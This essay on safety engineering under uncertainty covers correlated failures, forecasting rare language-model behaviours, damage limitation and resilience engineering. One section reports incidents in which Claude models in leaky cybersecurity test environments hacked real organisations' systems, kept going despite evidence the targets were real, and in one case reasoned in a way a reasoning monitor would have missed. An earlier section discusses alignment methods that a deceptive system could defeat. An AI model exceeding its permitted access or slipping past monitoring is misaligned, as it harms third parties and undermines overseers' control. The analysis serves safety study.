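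Multiplying failure probabilities is defensible in at least one design. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a system in which a complicated main program runs alongside a second one that is simple enough to be possibly free of faults. If the main program fails on one demand in 10,000, and there is a 1% chance that the simple one contains any fault, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most one in a million. Hard inputs don't invalidate this calculation, because a program without faults gets them right too. An assessor still has to justify the 1%, but that requires a judgement about one small program rather than about how two large ones will fail together.

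### Do AI safety methods fail together?

AI companies increasingly rely on several imperfect safety methods at once. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) consider ten methods that each fail with a probability of 0.1. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten methods fail together is one in ten billion. If the methods always fail in the same circumstances, that chance is one in ten, and nine of the methods add no protection. Even if only a tenth of each method's failures were common to all ten, the chance would be about one in a hundred.

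Dung and Mai compared seven methods for aligning AI systems, meaning training or designing them to do what people intend. They asked which of seven conditions could make each method fail, such as a sudden jump in capability, collusion between AI systems, or a system pretending during training to share its developers' aims.

Three methods that fit easily into how companies already train AI have nearly the same weaknesses. One rewards answers that people rate highly, another uses ratings from another AI, and the third trains a strong system on the judgements of a weaker one. All three could fail if a system deceives its trainers early on, or if checking an answer is no easier than producing it.

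Two other methods, debate and representation engineering, complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, which might expose a deceptive system but would not work if the debaters colluded. Representation engineering changes a system's internal patterns, so it doesn't depend on debaters or judges, but a system that became deceptive early might evade it. Both methods, like all the others except Scientist AI, are vulnerable if good behaviour in training fails to carry over to new situations. Scientist AI is a proposal for systems that explain and predict without pursuing goals, but companies may not accept a less capable product.

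These are judgements about how the methods should behave, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. The paper is also inconsistent about one method, iterated amplification, which its summary table lists as not prone to deception or collusion but its text says may be prone to both. Methods can share a possible weakness without failing at the same time, so the table cannot provide the "tenth of failures shared" that a calculation needs. But it does identify candidates for what Eckhardt and Lee would call hard inputs. A capable system that hides its aims would be hard for most of these methods at once, and adding another method with the same weakness would help little.

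### How often will the next failure be new?

An organisation with a long record of failures can estimate how often it will meet a kind of failure that isn't on the record. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good worked out the method while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. Ecologists use it to estimate how many animals belong to species they have not yet found.

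Suppose an operator has sorted 1,000 incidents into kinds, and 40 of those kinds have occurred only once. Each of those 40 incidents, and no others, would have been new to someone who had seen the other 999. They make up 4% of the record, and the Good–Turing estimate takes this as the chance that the next incident will be of a kind the operator has never seen.

An operator can use the estimate to judge whether a list of known failures is nearly complete, without a theory of what the unseen failures are. At 1,000 incidents a year, a 4% chance that an incident is of a kind not seen before means about 40 such incidents next year, so there should be people on duty who can improvise.

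An estimate of unseen failures based on past incidents depends on how finely the operator sorts the record. "Disk failure" may be one kind with 200 incidents, or dozens of kinds if the record separates manufacturers and causes, and finer sorting will usually produce more kinds with only one incident. The incidents must also come from a system that isn't changing much, because a redesign can introduce failures that the old record could not contain.

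The Good–Turing estimate also covers only whether the next incident will be of a new kind, not how severe it will be. It gives every incident the same weight, so an unfamiliar printer jam counts as much as a new kind of failure that destroys the plant. NASA's safety margin for unlisted risks, by contrast, counts only losses of the crew or vehicle.

### Forecasting from near misses

Extreme-value theory uses the largest events on record to estimate how often still larger ones will occur. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in 1953, the Dutch government used the theory to set the height of its sea defences. Engineers had less than a century of reliable tide records but wanted to find the water level that the sea would exceed only once in 10,000 years. They studied how quickly high water levels became rarer as they rose, and assumed that the same pattern continued above the highest level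 measured.

The method works only if future extremes have the same kind of cause as the recorded ones. A century of storm surge records is a reasonable guide to a worse storm surge, but it contains no information about tsunamis.

Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues applied the theory to AI in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A company might test a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on a few thousand requests before the model answers billions from the public. If none of 1,000 test requests produces dangerous instructions, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3 in 1,000 for the failure rate on such requests. At a rate just below that limit, billions of similar requests could still produce millions of dangerous responses.

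Language models offer better evidence than a simple count. A model generates words at random according to probabilities that researchers can calculate, so they can estimate how likely a harmful answer was even when the model gave a safe one. Jones, Tong and colleagues looked at this probability for the most dangerous request in sets of different sizes and found that it rose in a regular way as the sets grew.

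In an invented example, the chance of a harmful answer to the worst request might be:

| Number of requests | Chance for the worst request | How the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) | Calculated in testing |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) | Calculated in testing |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | Calculated in testing |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100 (10⁻²) | Forecast |
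| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 (10⁻¹) | Forecast |

Each time the number of requests rises tenfold, the exponent halves. A developer who only counted harmful answers would probably have seen none in 10,000 tests. A developer who extrapolated the trend would expect at least one of a million requests from users to have a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer each time it was sent.

Checks against larger sets of requests showed that the forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many requests as had been tested. The forecast behaviours included helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power. This is an advance on the rule of three, but going from thousands of tests to billions of users means extrapolating a thousand times further than those checks did. The test requests also have to resemble what users will send, and people trying to break a system's safeguards search deliberately for the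 requests that work. Most importantly, somebody has to name a harmful behaviour before anyone can forecast its probability. Good–Turing does cover new kinds of failure, but it ignores their severity, so neither method can estimate the chance of a new kind of catastrophe.

### How airliners earn confidence

Fatal airliner crashes are extremely rare, which seems to contradict much of this pessimism. Yet tests can't show that a critical system will fail less than once in a billion hours, and multiplying failure probabilities together is unreliable. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), John Downer argues that people's trust in airliners is justified by a very long service history and designs that change very little, not by the certification calculations.

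Airlines fly thousands of similar aircraft for tens of millions of hours a year, so rare faults come to light. Investigators work out what happened, and manufacturers correct the design. Those lessons stay useful because each new aircraft is much like the last. Most jet airliners still have the general layout of the Boeing 707 of the 1950s, a metal tube with swept wings and engines hung beneath them. Manufacturers have passed over many promising ideas that would have made the old experience less relevant. Engineers who build something novel have only their tests to rely on, so a reasonable but false belief can go unnoticed and cause an epistemic accident.

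If 5,000 aircraft of one family each fly 3,000 hours a year, they accumulate 300 million hours in 20 years. If a certain failure has never happened in that time, the rule of three puts its rate below one per 100 million hours with 95% confidence. That limit is still ten times higher than the official figure for each system, one per billion hours. Service history therefore supports a claim about how often airliners crash better than it supports the official figure.

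Littlewood and Strigini had considered the same route in 1993. They accepted that a series of small improvements, each left in service long enough to build up a record, could in principle make an ordinary product extremely dependable. But a small change can have a large effect. For example, strengthening one part of a structure can shift the load to another part that was not built for it. In some large software systems, reliability eventually stops improving because each fix is as likely to add a fault as to remove one. They also knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are, so engineers can't calculate how much an old program's record should count toward a new one.

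The Boeing 737 MAX was the latest version of an aircraft that had been in service since the 1960s, and Boeing presented it as a modest update. One change was software that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after that sensor gave false readings, killing 346 people. The crashes count against the idea that a familiar design is safe, but they fit Downer's broader account quite well. The 737's long record was evidence about the parts that had stayed the same, and people wrongly took it as a reason to trust the new software too.

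The Boeing 787 is a harder case for Downer. Its fuselage is largely composite instead of aluminium, which is the kind of novelty he regards as dangerous, yet it had no fatal accident in its first ten years of service. That suggests tests and calculations can do more than he allows. A defender could reply that manufacturers had used composites in tails and other parts for decades, so the change was more gradual than it looks. Ten years is also not long for a structure to age, since the Aloha Airlines 737 that lost part of its roof was 19 years old.

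If Downer is right, few other dangerous technologies can earn confidence the way airliners did. Self-driving taxis are building up the necessary experience, but their software changes too often for all of it to carry over. Nuclear reactors are too few and too varied. The Reactor Safety Study predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. Confirming that from operating experience alone would take 60,000 reactor-years without a melt, four times as many as the world had accumulated by 2012.

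## Limiting the damage when the cause is unknown

At Three Mile Island about half of a reactor's core melted, yet little radioactive material escaped. The reactor stood inside a containment, a sealed building of steel and thick concrete. Its designers didn't have to foresee the stuck valve or the misleading light, because concrete holds back radioactive steam whatever released it. The Fukushima Daiichi reactors also had containments, though smaller ones. But the tsunami that led to the meltdowns also cut the power operators needed to cool the containments and relieve the pressure inside. Radioactive gas leaked out, and hydrogen exploded in the surrounding buildings.

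A barrier can limit damage even if nobody has listed the possible causes, provided that it holds in the circumstances that make it necessary. Suppose a barrier fails in one routine test out of 1,000, but one time in three during a flood. If floods cause half of all serious accidents, the barrier will fail in about one accident in six. The routine test result is accurate, but it is almost no help in predicting how often the barrier will fail in serious accidents.

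### Six ways to cap the damage

Engineers have several ways to limit harm from a failure they haven't identified, and each has a weak point.

| Means | Example | What has to stay true |
|---|---|---|
| Less hazardous material or energy | A plant makes a poisonous ingredient as it needs it instead of storing tonnes | Nothing adds material or energy that the calculation left out |
| Physical separation | Fuel tanks stand too far apart for a fire to spread | No pipe, vehicle or flood connects them |
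| Looser coupling | A reservoir supplies water for a day after the pumps stop | The slack outlasts the repair, and nobody has used it up to save money |
| Hard limits on automation | A trading program cannot hold more than a set value of shares | Something outside the program enforces the limit |
| Staged release | New software goes to 1% of users first | The fault shows up in that group, and soon enough |
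| Shutdown | A saw stops when the operator lets go | Stopping is safe, and the switch still works |

Removing the hazard is the most dependable of these. The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz summed it up as "what you don't have, can't leak." Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, puts eliminating a hazard first, making it rarer second, and reducing its effects last. For example, hospital staff sometimes connect a patient's feeding tube to the wrong line. Rules and training make the mistake rarer, but fittings that don't match make it impossible. *System safety* (2018) describes a similar solution for radioactive liquids, which a plant can store in containers that nobody can bring close together, because too much liquid in one place can start a chain reaction.

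The same approach helps with hazards that nobody has identified. A 20-kilogram delivery robot whose motor can't drive it faster than walking pace, 1.5 metres a second, carries about 22 joules of energy, compared with about 190,000 for a two-tonne car at 50 kilometres an hour. On level ground, no software fault can make the robot hit someone with more than about 22 joules. But rolling down a hill with a two-metre drop could add as much as 390 joules, because the motor's limit doesn't restrict the speed gained from gravity.

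Limits on automation are harder to get right. Knight Capital, the trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, might have been saved by a separate gateway that refused orders once the firm held $100 million of unintended shares. If prices then fell 10% before anyone could sell, the loss on those shares would be $10 million, whichever old code had started running. The gateway would have to apply one limit across all eight servers, since eight separate limits would allow $800 million. It would also have to limit the total traded, because a program that keeps buying high and selling low can lose large sums while holding few shares at any one time.

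Staged release protects well against common faults but poorly against rare ones. Suppose a company with a million users gives an update to 1,000 of them first. A fault that affects one user in 100 will almost certainly appear, and will affect only about ten people in that group. A fault that affects one in 10,000 has a 90% chance of affecting nobody in the first group, in which case the full release will affect about 100 people.

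Shutdown requires a state in which the system can safely stop. A reactor's fuel stays hot after the chain reaction ends, and an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Shutdown is still the most tempting of the six options because it seems to need no diagnosis.

### The barrier that was missing

AI companies test whether their models can break into computers, partly to learn how much harm the models could do if misused. The models are supposed to work on simulated networks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had instead gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The company later found a fourth incident.

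In all four incidents, the instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. This is hard to dispute and a good argument for containment, because engineers don't need to understand a model's reasoning to know that it can't reach a network it isn't connected to.

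The testers had also relied on that isolation in the rest of their setup. They ran the models without the usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests, and the prompts didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise. These choices were reasonable in a sealed environment, but they meant that a single mistake in the isolation left little to stop the models from hacking systems outside the test.

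The only remaining safeguard was the models' own restraint. One model recognised that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. Another stopped after concluding that its surroundings were real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran it from earlier points. In the case that most concerned Anthropic, the model's written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation despite strong evidence against this. In later tests, that model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

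Anthropic then checked whether its newer monitoring would have caught the incidents. The monitors that can block an action as it happens caught this sort of behaviour reliably. But a monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious case, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. This is a common-cause failure, since the same false premise could defeat both the model's restraint and a monitor.

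The missing barrier also went unnoticed. One incident took place in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it for at least six months. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 records, missed some of the tests with internet access. A wider search of about 481 million records found no further cases as serious. A simpler protection would be a small program that tries to reach the internet before each test and cancels the test if it connects, which would check the barrier itself rather than relying on a description of it.

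The incidents stayed fairly narrow because the models kept to the exercise they had been given, but that doesn't limit what they could have done. Isolation isn't always possible either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which testers deliberately gave a Claude model internet access and it took unauthorised actions online. A system that needs a connection to do its job needs some other barrier, and the model's behaviour is still an uncertain one. In a simulated version of the worst incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

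### Wildavsky's case for learning from errors

Limits on damage also let people make mistakes and learn from them, which Aaron Wildavsky thought was what made societies safe. His *Searching for Safety* argues that people can imagine far more dangers than will ever happen, and can't tell in advance which ones will. Guarding against each of them wastes most of the money spent, but people can use money held in reserve to deal with whichever danger appears.

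Resilience can be cheaper than prevention when there are many unlikely dangers, even if repairing the damage from one costs far more than preventing it. Suppose a company faces 100 independent dangers, each with a 1% chance of happening this year. Each costs £1 million to prevent or £10 million to repair afterwards. Preventing all of them would cost £100 million, while a reserve of £30 million would pay for up to three repairs, which would be enough about 98% of the time.

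Wildavsky's other main argument is that a rule against trying anything until someone has proved it safe, which he called trial without error, prevents people from learning what only a trial can reveal. The rule also harms people, because the same product is often both dangerous and protective. For example, patients can die from a new drug's side effects or from waiting for the drug.

However, the model works only if the company survives to make its repairs. If one of the 100 dangers would destroy it, a reserve would not help, and prevention is worth considering only for that danger. People also have to notice an error in time and connect it with its cause. Trial and error worked poorly for asbestos because the cancers took decades to appear, and by then builders had put it almost everywhere.

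Preventing a danger requires knowing about it, so the hardest case for Wildavsky's approach is a danger that is both fatal and unfamiliar. Taleb and colleagues, in their paper on the precautionary principle, argue that nobody should experiment where the harm could be irreversible and spread everywhere, because there would be no second trial. Their reasoning is sound even if one doubts that genetically modified crops, their main example, pose such a risk. Capping the damage is the best way to reconcile the two positions. If a failure can destroy one building but not the city, people can recover and learn from it, though this holds only for the kinds of failure that the cap covers.

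### Stretching past the plan

Reserves also run out. David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, studies what happens as a system reaches the edge of what it can handle. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2018), he calls a system brittle if its performance collapses quickly beyond that edge. The opposite is graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch when a surprise exceeds the system's normal limits, by finding new resources or changing priorities.

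Woods calls a system saturated when current demands have used up its capacity to respond. The useful measure is the risk of saturation, which compares the capacity left with what present and coming events will require. An intensive care unit with 20 beds and 18 patients seems to have room for two more. The anaesthetist Richard Cook found that staff in such units keep track of which patients they could safely move if someone sicker arrived. If four patients are "bumpable", the unit can take six more. A manager who sees only the bed count may consider the staff's informal arrangements inefficient and abolish them.

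Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many of the world's websites and protects them from attack, failed in a very brittle way on 18 November 2025. One of its services scores how likely each request is to come from an automated program. The scoring software uses a list of characteristics, called features, which Cloudflare updates every few minutes because attackers keep changing their methods. The software could accept up to 200 features and was using about 60 (Cloudflare, 2025). A change to database permissions added duplicate entries that pushed the list past 200. The software that handled web traffic then crashed instead of continuing with the previous list.

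The limit kept the software from using too much memory, as intended, but nobody had prepared a sensible response for when the list reached it. At the time, Cloudflare was moving customers between two versions of the traffic software. The newer version returned error pages. The older one kept working but gave every request a score of zero, which indicates a likely bot, so customers who used the scores to block bots also blocked real people. Customers on the older version who didn't use the scores noticed nothing.

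Staged release also failed here. Cloudflare was introducing the database change gradually, one part of the database at a time, but each new list went to the entire network, so a fault in one part of the database could affect every customer. The gradual change made the problem harder to diagnose because the network received a good list or a bad one depending on which part of the database produced it, and the service kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack, especially when the company's status page, which ran on separate systems, went down by coincidence.

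Cloudflare restored most traffic after about three hours by putting back an old list. Customers then tried to log in all at once, and the backlog overwhelmed the control panel for most of another hour until engineers added capacity. The company promised to check its own files as strictly as those from customers and to add more switches for turning off individual features across the network.

In *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025), the software engineer Lorin Hochstein treats the breach of the feature limit as saturation. The word suits the login backlog better, since people could see that queue growing and respond. The feature list went from well under its limit to causing a failure in one step. It had held 60 features against a limit of 200, so anyone measuring the risk of saturation that morning would have found a wide margin. Measuring that risk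 requires knowing what demands are coming, which is a form of anticipation. Woods might not object, because his *Resilience is a Verb* (2018) counts the ability to see trouble developing among the capacities that make a system resilient.

Graceful extensibility adds a reason to provide general tools for recovery. Hochstein recommends building controls that engineers can use in situations they have never seen. During Amazon's October 2025 outage, engineers could turn off automatic failover when it was doing harm. At Cloudflare, a working switch for bot scoring might have ended most of the trouble as soon as engineers identified the service responsible, before they understood the database. Such tools would not have prevented the surprise. Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare had another outage, which lasted about 25 minutes. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage*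 (2025) traces it to a change meant to protect customers from a newly discovered weakness.

### People as the last reserve

Most automated systems rely on people to handle whatever the designers left out. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that this arrangement is strange, because designers automate when they consider people unreliable and then leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator mostly watches, which people do badly for long periods when little happens, and loses skill through lack of practice. When something does go wrong, it is probably unusual, and the operator needs more skill than before. Operators get less practice as the automation improves, so those who run the most reliable systems may need the most training.

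In *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), Cook argued that complex systems always contain faults and keep running largely because people constantly make small adjustments. They move resources to where demand is highest, watch for early signs of trouble, and keep a way to retreat. These adjustments rarely appear in any procedure, so designers who replace people may remove a protection they didn't know they had.

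On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city. At one point it affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo's driverless taxis correctly treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may also send staff a request to confirm that its choice is safe, as Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and their requests arrived faster than staff could answer. Some cars waited in the road, adding to the congestion. One resident told Fortune (2025) that five of them were crowding the junction outside his home.

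A hypothetical example shows how quickly such an arrangement can fail. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, each answer takes a minute, and 25 staff are on duty. On average, about 17 of the staff are busy, and the cars hardly wait. If traffic lights go out and every car has to ask again after ten minutes of driving, the staff can still answer only 25 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer about every 40 minutes. It drives for ten of those minutes and stands still for the other 30. At any moment, about three-quarters of the fleet is blocking the road, even though every car is following its instructions and all the staff are constantly busy.

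Having a car ask a person for help works well when cars run into trouble separately, and Waymo reports that the confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages. But a city-wide power cut gives all the cars the same problem at once, and it can also cut them off from the people meant to help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile networks also went down during the outage.

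Woods names three ways in which adaptation breaks down, and this case shows some of each. Responses can be too slow for the pace of events, as they were here. Parts of a system can also work at cross-purposes, when each does something sensible but together they make matters worse. Stanford CIS, a research centre for internet law, observed that some stalled taxis were blocking others, so staff who treated each car separately might have trouble clearing them. Finally, people can keep using a method after conditions have changed. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was new, and now thought they needed refining for a larger fleet.

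Stopping is a good way to limit the damage one car can do when its software can't interpret a situation. It is much less safe when hundreds of cars stop during an earthquake or a fire, because they could block emergency vehicles. Waymo eventually paused the service, told cars to pull over where appropriate, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It also decided to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. That should reduce the backlog next time, but it creates a problem Bainbridge would recognise, because staff will get less practice and the cases that still reach them will be stranger.

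### Should safety experts study success?

If people's adjustments keep systems working, those adjustments seem worth studying even when no accident has occurred. The Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel based what he calls Safety-II on this idea. EUROCONTROL's *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2022), a white paper for European air traffic control, describes Safety-I as the familiar view that safety means having as few things as possible go wrong. Hollnagel (2017) defines Safety-II as a condition in which as many things as possible go right, and as the ability to succeed under varying conditions.

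If one operation in 10,000 goes badly, an investigator who looks only at failures ignores the other 9,999. Some of those probably had the same staff shortage or missing equipment, but someone found a way around it. Unless the hospital learns about these workarounds, it can't support the staff who use them, and it might respond to the failure with a rule that makes the workarounds impossible.

Nancy Leveson rejects most of this. In *Safety III* (2020), she calls Safety-I a straw man and writes that in 40 years she has never met an engineer who believed that people could foresee and prevent everything. In a later paper, she argues that "going right" is too vague to define safety, since a chemical plant can meet its production target every day while polluting the neighbourhood. She also doubts that success teaches much, because people who skip a step without harm conclude that it is unnecessary,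 and they discover where the danger begins only once they are in it.

Leveson's most useful objection is that people can rescue a failing system only under three conditions, which she draws from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. They must be able to tell that something is wrong, get accurate information in time, and have some way to intervene. At Fukushima, the flood destroyed the electrical equipment on which the operators' instruments depended, and skilled people could neither monitor the reactors nor cool them. Leveson mistakenly says that this also kept them from shutting down the nuclear reaction, which had stopped automatically after the earthquake. Waymo's staff could presumably answer each car correctly, but not in time. In both cases, the remedy lay more in the design of the system than in the people.

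Surfing Complexity's *safe by design* (2020) traces the deeper difference between Leveson and resilience engineers to what they expect of design. Leveson thinks engineers should design systems to be safe, and that an accident shows the design was wrong. Resilience engineers expect every design to meet something it can't handle, and want to know what people will do when that happens. The two sides are closer than their argument suggests. Leveson accepts that it may be impossible to design for every unforeseen event, and wants systems that give people information and controls. Hollnagel ultimately recommends the older safety methods alongside his own, which Leveson complains about.

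Neither side has strong evidence that its method prevents more harm. *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well within healthcare* (Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 articles describing 16 tools based on Safety-II. Five of the tools were untested, and few studies measured what happened to patients. A medical unit that analysed its successful cases more than halved its rate of cardiac arrests, and a children's intensive care unit that praised good prescribing reduced its use of antimicrobial drugs by 6.5%. But a Swedish ward that regularly discussed what had gone well found little change in its safety culture. Most of the research was descriptive, so it is hard to tell whether the tools caused the improvements.

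Leveson points to aviation, where accident rates have fallen sharply. But airlines also had decades of experience with similar aircraft, so the record can't show how much her kind of engineering contributed. She cites more than 20 applications of her approach to healthcare as promising, but many are theses, workshop talks and hazard analyses. These can show that the method finds problems, but not that fewer patients come to harm.

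Ordinary learning from mistakes has a disappointing record too. *The Rise of Patient Safety-II* (Carson-Stevens, Donaldson and Sheikh, 2018) notes that relatively few evaluations of patient safety work show convincing reductions in harm. For now, the strongest case for Safety-II is that it can help discover which informal adjustments a system depends on before someone removes them, but it is a weak basis for cutting back on hazard analysis.

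### Regulators that assume failure

Some regulators now require companies to plan for failures without asking how likely they are. Britain's financial regulators began to develop such rules in 2018, the year the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system and locked many of them out of their accounts. TSB took eight months, until December, to return to normal.

The rules, which took effect in March 2022, require the banks, insurers and other firms they cover to identify the services whose loss would seriously harm customers or the financial system. For each service, the firm sets an impact tolerance, the most disruption people could tolerate, usually given as a length of time. A bank might decide, for example, that customers can't go without payment services for more than a day. It then lists the people, technology and suppliers that the service depends on, and tests whether it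 could stay within that limit.

Unlike an error budget, an impact tolerance applies to each disruption separately. It is also based on the harm to customers, so a bank can't excuse itself by saying that the failure was improbable.

An impact tolerance is still a target, and setting it at one day doesn't prevent a two-day outage. The firm has to show that it can recover in time in "severe but plausible" scenarios. Deciding what is plausible requires some anticipation, but it is easier than listing causes. A bank can practise working without its main data centre and learn lessons that apply to fires, floods and bad software updates, as long as the cause hasn't corrupted the backup too.

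Since 31 March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within their tolerances in such scenarios. Many of them depend on the same few technology companies, so even a well-prepared bank can still lose its services at the same time as its competitors. Separate British rules for these "critical third parties" took effect in January 2025, but they apply only to suppliers that the Treasury designates. It had designated none when an Amazon outage disrupted several British banks that October, and Parliament's Treasury Committee asked why Amazon had not been designated. The European Union, whose own digital resilience rules had applied since January, designated 19 suppliers in November, including Amazon's cloud business.
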